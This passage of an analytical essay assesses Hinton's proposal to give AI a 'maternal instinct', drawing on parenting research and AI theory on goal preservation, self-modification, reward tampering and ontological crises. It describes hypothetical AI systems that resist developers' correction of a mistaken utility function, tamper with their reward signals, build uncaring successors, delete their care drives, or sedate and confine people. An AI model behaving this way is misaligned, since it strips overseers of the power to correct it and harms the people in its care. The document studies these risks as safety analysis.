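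Regret is much more common than abandonment. Konrad Piotrowski estimated in 2021, from two national samples in Poland, that 10% to 14% of parents regretted having children. But parents can regret having children and still love them. When Orna Donath interviewed 23 Israeli mothers who regretted becoming mothers, many stressed that they loved their children. Kukura's *Normalizing Maternal Ambivalence* quotes an anonymous mother who called having her son the worst mistake of her life and had not thought it possible "to love someone so much but also regret creating them".

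This woman has reflected on her situation about as harshly as anyone could, and she would undo the choice that made her a mother. That judgement has not ended her love for her son.

Kukura, a legal scholar, reports that psychologists regard milder conflicts, such as mixed feelings about one's children, as common and normal, and that sociologists trace many of these feelings to a lack of paid leave and affordable childcare. She also notes that a mother in the United States who admits to such feelings risks having them used against her in a custody dispute or even a prosecution. Some mothers surely keep quiet for this reason, so surveys may miss the worst cases.

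Parents therefore seem to rarely reason their way out of an established attachment. This may be because they don't want to stop caring, or because they can't even if they want to. A mother who wished she could stop loving a violent son would have no reliable way to do so, and researchers observing her would count her among the parents whose love had lasted.

### If maternal instinct is a myth

The journalist Chelsea Conaboy argued in a 2022 essay for The New York Times that maternal instinct, as something "innate, automatic and distinctly female", is a myth. She wrote that men built it up over decades by promoting a picture of what a mother should be and calling it science. Dupré raised this objection against Hinton in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. Many women feel no immediate bond with their babies, and Dupré doubts that anyone could build into a machine an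 instinct that may not exist in people. In McGill University's *Dr. Michael Meaney featured in Toronto Star*, the neuroscientist Michael Meaney calls maternal instinct "sheer nonsense" and says that years of experience and a mother's present circumstances, including her finances, shape her motivation.

Other writers think Conaboy went too far. Why Evolution Is True's *Is maternal instinct a misogynistic myth* (2022) says that she never defines the instinct, and proposes defining it as a greater average tendency in females than in males to care for offspring, which biologists can measure in many species. Harrington (2022) accuses her of playing down nature so that every kind of parent will seem alike.

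Much of this dispute is about whether mothers differ from fathers, which hardly matters for AI. Hinton's argument requires only that some agents reliably come to care for a weaker being. Conaboy is largely right that this isn't automatic in humans, since attachment often takes weeks and depends on help and contact. But the mice without hormone receptors had pups of their own and still did not become normal mothers. Learning to care for young seems to require a brain that is ready to learn it, and evolution supplied that readiness.

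If care is learned, the analogy with AI becomes stronger in one respect, because training is also a kind of learning and adoptive parents show that care can begin without pregnancy or birth. But it also becomes weaker, because developers could no longer copy a finished instinct. They would have to supply both the readiness to care and the right experience, and consider what happens if the experience stops. A parent sees the child every day, whereas an AI system might go for long periods without dealing with the people it is supposed to care for.

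### Does care need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard has a more basic objection, according to *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026). He argues that a human mother's care depends on her body chemistry and the way her brain works, and that a computer has nothing similar. A machine could at best simulate caring, and a simulation doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

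One reply is to define care by its function, meaning the part it plays in what an agent notices and does. Functionalist philosophers take this view of the mind in general, and think that a pain or a desire is whatever fills the right role between perception, other mental states and behaviour. On this view, a system has a care drive if it notices when people are in trouble, puts their needs ahead of its other aims and helps them even when it loses something by doing so. In a mouse, progesterone makes certain neurons form connections, so that pups get a stronger response. Training also changes the connections in a network so that some inputs get a stronger response, and it might do a similar job without hormones.

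Some critics of functionalism argue that neurons and computer chips use energy in such different ways that a process that is practical in one may be far too slow or use too much energy in the other. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could copy a mother's brain part by part, but a weaker reason to doubt that some other mechanism could fill the same role, just as adoptive parents come to care for a child without the hormones of pregnancy.

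The functional reply doesn't fully answer Thagard's point about incentives. Like the babysitter who gets up only for the pay, a system could fill most of the role until its incentives changed. So the definition has to include what the system would do if it no longer benefited from being kind, and developers would have to test for that. But whether the objection holds then depends on the particular system, so it doesn't prove that all machines must fail.

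Physiology also makes maternal care hard for a mother to remove deliberately. She cannot lower her oxytocin by deciding to, or remove the connections that pregnancy left in her hypothalamus. Hrdy describes the system that produces maternal commitment as full of redundancies and failsafes, so a mother who lost one source of attachment would still have others. An AI system with access to its own weights might be able to edit its equivalents of these hormones and connections. In the mice, deleting one receptor in one type of neuron was enough to prevent normal mothering. If an AI system's care depended on a similarly small component, a small edit might remove it.

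The human evidence therefore comes from parents who could not remove their own drive to care, which people fear an AI system might do. It gives good grounds for thinking that reflection alone seldom destroys an established attachment, but it is much weaker evidence of how many parents would keep that attachment if they could switch it off on a bad night.

People have come closest to editing their care by stopping it from forming. Hrdy quotes a Frenchwoman who visited a neighbour in 1781, the day after the neighbour gave birth to a daughter. The baby lay in a room far from its mother, sucking its fingers and waiting for the hired nurse. Hrdy points out that such arrangements kept a mother from responding to her baby before nursing could begin. An AI system that builds its own successor could do something similar by leaving out the training that would make it care. The successor would never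 form an attachment, so people would have to rely on the care of the system that built it.

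## Would an agent that cares choose to go on caring?

Hinton argues that an agent that cares about someone would choose to go on caring, because it can see what would happen to them if it stopped. In his interview with Zhao, he gave the example of asking a mother whether she would like to turn off her maternal instincts or stop being annoyed by crying babies. He said most mothers would say no, because they realise it "would be very bad for the baby". He said a system able to change its own code likewise "won't want to because it cares about us".

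He had given the same reason at Ai4 a few months earlier. According to Rogelberg, he said there that most AI mothers would keep the instinct "because they don't want us to die". He said "most" both times, and he relies on the other AI mothers to handle the exceptions, since he thinks only they could control a rogue one. That might work if each system decided independently. But a company may run thousands of copies of one system, and copies would probably reason alike, so either nearly all would keep the drive or nearly all would delete it.

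Hinton's guess that mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instinct is plausible, though nobody has offered real mothers the choice. A mother might be much happier without the instinct on a bad night, but she would refuse because she is thinking about the baby. That reason doesn't depend on hormones or on whether she enjoys motherhood, so any agent that cares about someone could reason in the same way.

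### The general argument

Researchers had already made this argument about goals of every kind. They call the resulting tendency goal preservation. An agent protects its present goals because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a workshop in 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. It would then work against everything it used to want. An agent that foresaw this would guard its goals carefully, especially while rewriting its own software, because a small mistake could affect everything it did afterwards.

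In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. He says an agent will readily change its subgoals when it learns something new. A system that stops phoning an old man every morning because he prefers visits has changed a subgoal, but it cares about him as much as before.

Yudkowsky's illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he can see that he will kill some of them if he takes the pill, so he refuses it. Yudkowsky used a similar example against people who thought safe AI was impossible because a powerful system could edit any constraint out of its code. He replied that access to its own code lets a system change its motives but doesn't give it a motive to do so.

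All of these examples follow one decision rule. An agent accepts a change to itself only if

expected outcome with the change > expected outcome without it

where the agent judges both outcomes by its present values. "Expected" means that the agent averages over the possible outcomes according to how likely they are. The words "present values" do most of the work. After taking the pill, Gandhi might be delighted with his new life as a murderer, but his later delight doesn't count, because the man deciding whether to swallow the pill doesn't value it.

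The rule also covers successors. A system choosing the training data for the next model can compare how people would fare under a caring model and an uncaring one. If it cares about those people, it has a reason to pass its care on. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself and move between machines, so it may have more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve any particular copy of itself. A caring system might therefore readily agree to be replaced, provided its successor cared too.

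### When a caring agent would change itself anyway

The rule doesn't forbid every loss of care. On the forum LessWrong, a writer called erratio asked whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, and suggested a case in which he is the only person who can kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. If the pill led Gandhi to kill the researcher and save millions of people, he would have a reason to take it. He might still refuse because he thinks he must never kill, but then he wouldn't be following the rule, under which only outcomes matter.

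An AI system could face a less exotic version of this problem. If criminals know that a system will do anything to save the people in its care, they can control it by threatening those people. Omohundro describes a related case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds a desire for retribution to its values and lets its opponents see this, so that they are afraid to harm it. A caring system might similarly make itself provably indifferent to threats against people, so that nobody would gain by making them. This would probably protect people most of the time. But if a criminal went ahead with a threat anyway, the system would no longer be willing to meet the demands that could save them.

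Bostrom gives several other reasons why an agent might change its final goals. For example, other people may have preferences about what the agent wants. An eighteen-year-old may ask her mother to worry about her less, and the mother may try because she cares about her. An agent might also discard some of its values to save storage and processing if it expects them never to matter. A system that looked after only adults might drop whatever made it care about children, and nobody would notice until it began working in a school.

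People sometimes gladly accept a change in their values. Bostrom mentions people who don't much like children but decide to have one, expecting to love the child once it arrives. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or may want experiences that only parents have. Since these people come to care more, their example gives no reason to expect an agent to stop caring. But it does show that the general argument describes a tendency with exceptions, even among agents that understand how their values will change.

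### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when the argument holds. Their agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will use from then on. A utility function is a rule that gives every situation a score, here between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects over time, but counts later ones for less:

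total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the score at the first step, u₂ the score at the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, for instance, a score of 1 counts as 0.9 a step later and as 0.81 a step after that.

Once an agent can change itself, this sum becomes ambiguous. The agent might score a future situation by the utility function it has now or by the one it will have then. It might also predict its future actions correctly, or assume that it will go on acting as it does now even after it has changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish three agents:

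| Agent | Judges the future by | Allows for how a change will affect its actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future values | Either way | Gives itself values that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present values | No | May damage its values by accident |
| Realistic | Its present values | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

In their example, a hedonistic agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its total discounted utility is then 10, the highest possible, and it never has to win another game. A hedonistic system that looked after old people could do the same, and would then give a perfect score to a day when a patient fell and lay on the floor until evening.

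The ignorant agent judges its options by its present values, but it doesn't realise that changing itself will change what it does. It expects to go on looking after its patients even if it deletes the part that makes it do so. It is therefore indifferent to deleting that part, and might do so just to free some memory.

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goals. It sees that a chess player content with every result would lose more games, and it cares now about winning them. The proof generalises this reasoning. If a new version of the agent would act worse, by the agent's present values, in some situation that could come up, adopting it would lower the total value the agent expects, so the agent will not choose it. Any version it adopts must therefore choose as well as the original would have, and the same is true of every later change. The agent can still make its code faster, because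 that does no harm by its present values. A modified version could also act badly in situations that the agent's own choices never lead to, but this should not affect what it actually does.

Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since they define good performance by the values it starts with. But their result is stronger than an earlier one by Bill Hibbard, who proved only that at least one of the best courses of action for such an agent leaves its values alone. Everitt and colleagues show that all of them are safe in this sense, even when the agent breaks ties at random.

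It is hard to know which kind of agent a developer has built. Everitt and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize reward, is close to the hedonistic design. But a system trained with rewards need not end up reasoning about rewards, just as people don't reason about fitness even though natural selection shaped them for it. The mother in Hinton's example is a realistic agent because she predicts what she would do without the maternal instinct and judges the result by the love she has for her baby now.

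### Pull and evaluative weight

Even a realistic agent will delete its care if it doesn't value the recipient enough. Suppose a system looks after an old man and also has its own research project. If it keeps its care drive, his welfare will be 10 and its research will score 4. If it deletes the drive, it will spend most of its time on research, so his welfare will fall to 2 and its research will rise to 9. When the system judges which outcome is better, it counts each point of research as 1 and each point of his welfare as w, the evaluative weight of the drive.

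Keeping the drive is worth 10w + 4 and deleting it is worth 2w + 9. Keeping it wins when

10w + 4 > 2w + 9

which means that 8w > 5, or w > 0.625. If w is 1, keeping the drive wins by 14 to 11. If w is 0.5, deleting it wins by 10 to 9.

The threshold for w is the research gained divided by the welfare lost, here 5/8, so it depends on what the system could do with its time. If deleting the drive raised its research score to 40 instead of 9, w would have to be above 36/8, or 4.5. Hinton wants systems that care more about people than about themselves, which one could read as a w above 1. A w of 1 is well above the first threshold but far below the second. A system that became far better at its own projects would have to give people much more weight to keep the drive, unless the harm from neglecting them grew as quickly.

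The calculation leaves out an important option. If w is 0.5, the system thinks it would be better to spend its time on research, but it doesn't obviously need to delete anything to do that, because it could simply neglect the old man. Someone who thinks his job matters more than his garden can go to work without an operation to remove his interest in gardening.

The system has a reason to delete the drive only if the drive makes it act against its own judgement. We therefore need a second number, p, for the drive's pull, or how strongly it affects behaviour. We suppose that while the drive is in place, the system behaves as if each point of the old man's welfare were worth p. By the same arithmetic as before, it looks after him when p is above 0.625 and neglects him when p is below that.

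| | Evaluative weight above 0.625 | Evaluative weight below 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull above 0.625** | Looks after him and keeps the drive | Looks after him but would rather delete the drive |
| **Pull below 0.625** | Neglects him but would like a stronger drive | Neglects him and gains nothing by deleting the drive |

Hinton's argument works in the top left. The danger of deletion is in the top right, where the drive influences the agent more than it matters to the agent. Many smokers are in this position with nicotine. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* compares Gandhi's pill with medicine for hay fever. People with an untreated pollen allergy have to care about pollen because sneezing keeps interrupting their thoughts. But pollen doesn't matter to them in any deeper sense, so they would take a pill to stop caring about it and feel that they had lost nothing.

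In the bottom left, self-modification would help the recipient. A father may love his son and still miss most of the boy's football matches because he can't put down his phone. If he could make his concern for his son influence his actions more, he probably would.

The outcome at the bottom right is also bad for the old man. The system still has its care drive but has decided that its research matters more and acts accordingly, so his welfare is 2, the same as if the system had deleted the drive. People who check only whether a system has tampered with its motives would find nothing wrong.

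Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" for a related reason. He thinks it suggests a tug that willpower can sometimes resist, whereas the goals he has in mind may involve no tug at all. He points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good reason to. Human care usually involves both a tug and a reason. A mother is drawn to her baby and also thinks its life matters enormously, so we rarely have to ask which of the two keeps her there.

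Until an AI system can edit itself, a developer can't tell its weight from its behaviour. Two systems with a pull of 0.9 would both look after the old man, even if one had a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Once they could edit themselves, the first would keep its drive and the second would delete it. Training that rewards kind behaviour acts on the pull, because the pull produces the behaviour. It may also raise the weight, but it isn't guaranteed to.

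Omohundro imagines developers trying to stop a system from changing itself by making it feel something like nausea whenever it thinks about editing its source code. He expects the system to treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another agent to do the editing. If developers gave it care as a mere compulsion that mattered little to it, the system would probably find a way around that too.

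### Care for the child, or relief from the noise

Hinton's account of mothers mixes motives that the argument treats very differently, including a mother's distress at her baby's crying and her concern for the baby. Both usually lead her to pick up the baby, but they lead to different choices when someone offers her the switch.

A hypothetical mother might have no concern for her baby and want only to stop hearing it cry. She could feed it, which is tiring and works for a few hours. She could also put in earplugs, or turn off the part of her brain that makes crying unpleasant. By her present values, the last option is best, because it gives her permanent relief with no downside. The argument for stability supports keeping a motive only when losing it would make things worse by the agent's own standards. Here losing it would make things better, so the argument gives her a reason to delete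 the drive.

A mother who cares about her child will refuse to stop caring, as Hinton says. She may even want to keep her distress at the baby's crying, because it gets her out of bed. But if she had a perfectly reliable alarm, she could turn off that distress without harming the baby, and her concern would give her no reason to object. A caring agent will protect its concern for the recipient, but it will keep its other caring mechanisms only as long as it thinks they are useful.

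Human maternal care has a lot of redundancy. A confident AI system might remove mechanisms it considered unnecessary and then have no backup if its concern later weakened.

An AI system's goal may resemble relief from the noise if it refers to a signal rather than to the recipient of care. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and just increase the number, which would be pointless if its goal were to win games. Researchers use the term reward tampering for an agent's interference with the signal that is supposed to measure its success.

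Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a more general form of it. They gave theoretical agents a "delusion box", which let an agent control its own inputs. The box undermined agents that sought reward, agents that sought a goal and agents that sought to predict their next observation. Only an agent that sought knowledge behaved as expected, presumably because an agent can't learn much from inputs it has made up.

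Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent will not change its utility function, but they state explicitly that this doesn't stop the chess agent from reprogramming the chessboard to report a win. If the utility function refers to reports of winning, the agent can keep it and still do nothing useful. Similarly, a system that wants old people to report that they are content could write the reports itself, and its motive would be stable but would not be a care drive.

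Omohundro advises defining the goal in terms of what we want to happen in the world. This is quite easy in chess, where everyone agrees what a win is, but much harder for a person's welfare. A system's concept of welfare may also change as it learns.

### Would a superintelligence make itself inert?

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), Telmo Menezes reaches the opposite conclusion to Hinton's. He argues that any sufficiently advanced AI that people design will learn how to change its utility function, replace it with one that is always satisfied, and then do nothing. If he is right, an engineered care drive can last only until the system is capable enough to change it.

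Menezes's example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. After n moves, a solved puzzle scores 100 − n and an unsolved one scores −n. The puzzle he shows takes two moves to solve, so the best possible score is 98. He then lets the program replace the scoring rule with one that returns infinity however the tiles are arranged. Infinity is more than 98, so the program changes the rule and leaves the puzzle unsolved.

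But this compares a score under the old rule with a score under the new one. A realistic agent would use the old rule for both. If changing the rule takes one step, the puzzle is still unsolved afterwards, and the old rule gives that position −1. The agent prefers 98 to −1, so it solves the puzzle. Menezes describes a hedonistic agent and assumes that every designed intelligence must be one, but Everitt and colleagues show in work from the same year that a designed intelligence need not be hedonistic.

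He also relies heavily on the claim that people can't protect a utility function from something much cleverer than they are. That is probably true, but it shows only that the system could change its values, not that it would want to, just as a mother who could switch off her care for her child could still choose not to.

Menezes reaches the odd conclusion that protecting a designed system's values makes it more dangerous. He calls the level of intelligence at which a system can defeat the best human safeguards the "protection limit". He argues that the usual dangers of AI apply to systems that are cleverer than people but still below this limit, and that better safeguards widen this range. A system that took longer to reach its utility function would also have more time to start an evolutionary process, whose products would fight to survive. The conclusion follows only if the system would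 satisfy itself and then stop, which a realistic agent will not do.

His argument does apply to systems that want a high reading rather than the result it is meant to measure. Even these systems might not become inert. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a hedonistic agent could go on caring about its own survival so that it could keep enjoying its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. In other cases, it might not mind being shut down. Either outcome would be a disaster for people who had come to depend on its care.

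A weaker version of Menezes's claim is harder to dismiss. Over a long enough time, a system might damage its values by mistake. Most damaged systems would still want something, and might notice that something was wrong and try to repair the damage. But a system that had become satisfied with everything would have no reason to change back. It could reach the state Menezes predicts without ever having preferred to.

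### Agents with mixed or unclear motives

Hinton's argument is sound for an ideal agent. Suppose an agent foresees the results of each change to itself, judges those results by its present values, and gives enough weight to what actually happens to the people it cares for. It will not make a change that it expects to leave them worse off unless it gains something it values more. This holds however intelligent the agent is, so extra intelligence alone would not lead it to abandon them.

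Such an agent would protect a mistaken care drive just as firmly. Everitt and colleagues point out that if developers gave it the wrong utility function and later tried to correct it, the agent would resist. Suppose the developers forgot to include people's privacy. The agent would predict that a corrected version of itself would leave some people unwatched, and by its present values that would be a loss. A realistic agent meant to learn its values gradually might even modify itself to stop learning, to protect the values it had so far.

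Real agents also make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that the reassuring result of Everitt and colleagues no longer holds for agents with limited rationality. Even rare mistakes can add up. For example, if a system rewrites itself 100 times and each rewrite has a 1% chance of accidentally destroying its care, the care has about a 37% chance of surviving them all (0.99^100). A system that no longer cared would also have no reason to correct the mistake.

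An agent may also have motives that don't add up to a single judgement. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), by the Chalmers mathematician Olle Häggström, includes what he calls the messy case of human motivations among the possible weaknesses in Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. If an agent has no settled values to apply, the decision rule gives it no reason to protect its values.

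Suppose a system prefers spending an hour with a patient to doing research, research to paperwork, and paperwork to the hour with the patient. Omohundro thinks that a self-improving system will want to get rid of circular preferences like these, because it can waste resources going round in circles and other agents can exploit it. It can break the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences. The patient comes first if it gives up preferring paperwork to him, and last if it gives up preferring him to research. The system's present values don't settle which repair is better, because they are what needs repairing. The patient's future might depend on something trivial, such as which preference the system happened to examine first.

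A system's evaluative weight might also vary from day to day. In the example of the old man, the system might give his welfare a weight of 0.8 just after talking to him and 0.5 when it is close to finishing its research. On most days it would refuse to delete the drive. But it can reconsider after each refusal, and a single deletion may be permanent.

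## Could an AI keep its care but change what the care means?

A system that would never delete its care could still come to treat people very differently, because its care relies on concepts, and learning changes concepts. Something similar happened in medicine from the late 1960s, when doctors in many countries began to define death by the loss of brain function as well as by the stopping of the heart. Some patients on ventilators, whom doctors would once have tried to keep alive, now counted as dead, and their organs could go to other people. Doctors cared about their patients as much as before, but that concern now led them to switch off these patients' ventilators.

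Most people accept that change. An AI system might revise its concepts in the same way with much worse results, and goal preservation would do little to prevent this. An agent resists what it regards as a change to its goals, but it would regard this revision as learning what its goal had meant all along.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Researchers call the general problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world consists of, and a crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new model in which its old goal has no clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms,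 and it has to work out what its goal means in that model.

Developers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it learns. De Blanc rejects this because such an agent may manipulate its inputs, so he tries to translate the goal instead.

His agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a value of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

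The method looks for a translation from the new squares to the old ones, and another back, based on how the squares behave rather than what they are called. Suppose the agent wants to predict what will happen if it steps right from a new square. It could translate that square into the old model, take the step there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

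A new square can translate to several old ones with different probabilities. Its value is an average:

value of new square = sum of (probability of each old square × value of that old square)

The table shows the best translation that de Blanc's program found. The last column applies that translation to the goal of standing on the second square from the left, which he doesn't discuss.

| New square | Old square it translates to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
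|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle square is worth about half, which gives us no information about what the agent wanted. Old square 2 was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but in the longer corridor those are two different squares. The middle square should be worth 0 if the agent wanted to be one step from the left end, and 1 if it wanted to be two steps from the right end. The method provides no way to choose between these, because the old goal didn't include a reason for wanting square 2.

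The result also depends on the search. De Blanc's program started from random values, settled on several different translations and kept the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for a certain class of models and would take far too much computation for large ones.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a concept is certain to carry over between two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different concepts. The first agent can be sure that its concept is recoverable from the second agent's concepts only if the concept accounts for everything the observations have in common and can be worked out from any one of them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, since the temperature of the whole gas can be worked out from any part of it.

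Wentworth and Lorell note that such concepts don't always exist, but also that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. An advanced system will therefore probably still have a concept of a person in pain. But welfare seems less like temperature, because a man's pulse, his mood and his plans for next year each reveal something different about how he is doing, and none of them reveals the rest.

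### Can learning leave a goal undefined?

In the corridor case, the old goal still refers to something, but the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that an agent might discover that its goal refers to nothing. He was responding to the hope that a "friendly AI", built to protect people and their values, would stay friendly as it improved itself because it would want to keep its goals. Tegmark accepts that this sounds plausible, but points out that the same system would also want a more accurate model of the world, and a better model might undermine the goal.

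Tegmark imagines a system that tries to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and churchgoing. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and concludes that there are no souls, which leaves its goal undefined. He thinks a goal such as making human life more meaningful might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

His argument is compatible with goal preservation. If there are no souls, the number in heaven is zero whatever the system does, so its present values rank every outcome equally and give it no reason to adopt or resist any particular new goal. The claim that a friendly AI would stay friendly therefore depends on the terms of its goal still applying to something.

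Tegmark also suggests that a system might come to find its goal banal, just as people who use contraception find the goal of spreading their genes banal. This is less convincing, because people never had that goal. The comparison works only if the developers' goal never became the system's own motive.

He also sets an unusually strict standard, on which a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. He concludes that only physical quantities such as energy or entropy are sure to stay well defined, and that maximising them might well eliminate us. But a concept can be clear in ordinary cases even if it is vague in unusual ones. Nurses look after patients without defining a patient in terms of particles, and no discovery in physics is likely to show that a drowning child doesn't need help.

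*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment site Arbital, gives a more general reply. It imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there is "really" no heat, or they could conclude that heat was moving particles all along and go on valuing it. The article recommends the second response as a default. Similarly, a system that learned that people consist of cells would have no reason to conclude that there was nobody to care for.

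But Arbital also points out that an agent that had stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued moving particles. A desire for consistency isn't enough to determine which of them a confused agent becomes, so developers would have to make the system inclined to keep its values when its understanding of the world changed. If people had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing it after learning that it was different from warmth. The terms in a care drive are likely to cause this kind of problem, since each covers several things that have usually occurred together.

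### Who is the recipient?

A system trained to care about people has learned mostly from people alive now. It might later have to decide whether its care extends to people not yet born, people with heavily altered brains, or uploads, which are computer models of a brain detailed enough to think and talk as its owner did. Nobody has made a human upload, but a system that lasted for centuries might encounter one.

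Suppose an AI's old model contains living people, worth 1 each, and dead people, worth 0. An upload talks like a living person but has no body, so the system treats it as half living and half dead, worth 0.5. If the resources that keep one man alive could run three uploads, the uploads would be worth 1.5, and the system would replace him. If it valued each upload at 0.3, they would be worth 0.9, and it would keep him alive. The threshold is one third, and the original goal doesn't determine whether an upload should be worth more or less than that.

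A system that cared about future people could also influence which people would exist, and easily pleased people would be the easiest to look after. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, finds a version of this in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", where a Machine feeds and houses everyone underground. Infants who seem likely to grow too strong are killed at birth. The narrator says it would have been "no true kindness" to let an athlete live, because he would have longed for trees to climb. Christian objects that a carer has to accept people as they are. The Machine could still report that it cared for everyone and that everyone was content.

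A bird's care drive can be directed at the wrong recipient. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, and its chick throws out the hosts' own eggs or chicks, yet the hosts still feed it. The hosts' drive responds to cues that normally come from their own young, and the cuckoo supplies those cues. According to *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls*, a one-week-old cuckoo's begging can be as loud as a whole brood's. Some cuckoos also adapt their calls to their hosts. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved Horsfield's bronze cuckoo chicks from their usual hosts' nests to those of another species. The chicks gradually changed their calls until they closely resembled those of the new hosts' young.

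A bird can feed a cuckoo it didn't raise. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of the observed feedings.

Cues don't work on every carer, though. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings beside barn swallow nests in north-east China, expecting cuckoo calls to make the parents bring more food. Males brought food less often when they heard the cuckoo calls than when they heard no recording. Females brought less only when the calls came from cuckoos that reed warblers had raised. The nests held the swallows' own chicks, so a false signal reduced the care that the proper recipients got.

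An AI system might learn to respond to cues in a similar way. If its training consisted of conversations in which people in trouble wrote distressed messages, it might learn to help whatever sends such messages, and other software could send far more of them than any person. A host bird never changes its mind about what a chick is, but an AI system that examined its own motives might see that distressed messages had always moved it to help, and conclude that its help was really for whatever sent them, whether or not the sender was a person.

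### What counts as welfare, and as help?

Carers already disagree about what they are trying to achieve. In *Introduction*, an essay on the social science of caregiving, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) distinguish three aims. A carer may try to improve someone's objective well-being, for example by giving an old woman her medicine. A carer may also go by what the person thinks is best, or provide resources that let the person pursue their own goals. The aims conflict when an elderly father insists on staying in a house that is no longer safe.

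In ordinary life, healthy people are often also fairly content and able to make their own choices. Training examples may therefore not show which of these the system should care about, just as the four-square corridor didn't show which description of square 2 mattered. A powerful system could easily bring about one without the others.

An AI that takes welfare to mean contentment may decide to sedate people. For example, a lonely widower needs friends, but they take months to find and may disappoint him. A drug would reliably make him feel content within an hour, and the AI could truthfully report that he was happier than he had been in years.

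An AI might also take helping to mean preventing harm. Many old people are injured in falls, and most falls happen when people get up and walk around. An AI that judged its success by the injuries it prevented would do very well by keeping the widower in a chair and locking the front door, and it could sincerely describe his confinement as careful protection.

Defining welfare as whatever a person chooses doesn't solve the problem either. Christian notes that a system inferring people's goals from their behaviour would by default help a compulsive gambler gamble. Gopnik told Early Childhood Matters that a carer has to work out whether what someone wants is what they need and, if not, which to give them.

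### Care that ends in independence

Paternalism is interference with people's choices for their own good. Parents of small children do this all day, and few people object, because a two-year-old can't judge the danger of an electrical socket. Parents also expect to stop. In *The cognitive science of caregiving*, by Gopnik and colleagues, Max Kleiman-Weiner builds this expectation into a mathematical model with two periods. The learner is with the carer in the first period and alone in the second. Good care in this model maximises how well the learner can expect to do alone.

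Suppose a system can do an old man's shopping or go with him while he does it himself. His week is worth 8 if the system does the shopping and 6 if he does, because he gets tired. If the system later leaves, his weeks will be worth 6 if he has kept the habit of shopping and 2 if he has lost it. Kleiman-Weiner's carer takes those later weeks into account and goes with him. A system that expects never to leave compares only 8 with 6 and does the shopping.

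Hinton compares the relationship to that of a mother and her baby, which is still in the first period. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Fortune (2025). A drive modelled on the care of infants could easily lack what makes a parent step back. Even human parents find stepping back difficult. In the same symposium, Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard reported data from more than 400 American parents of preschool children. Many misjudged their child's abilities or the benefits of letting the child try, and took over when they didn't need to.

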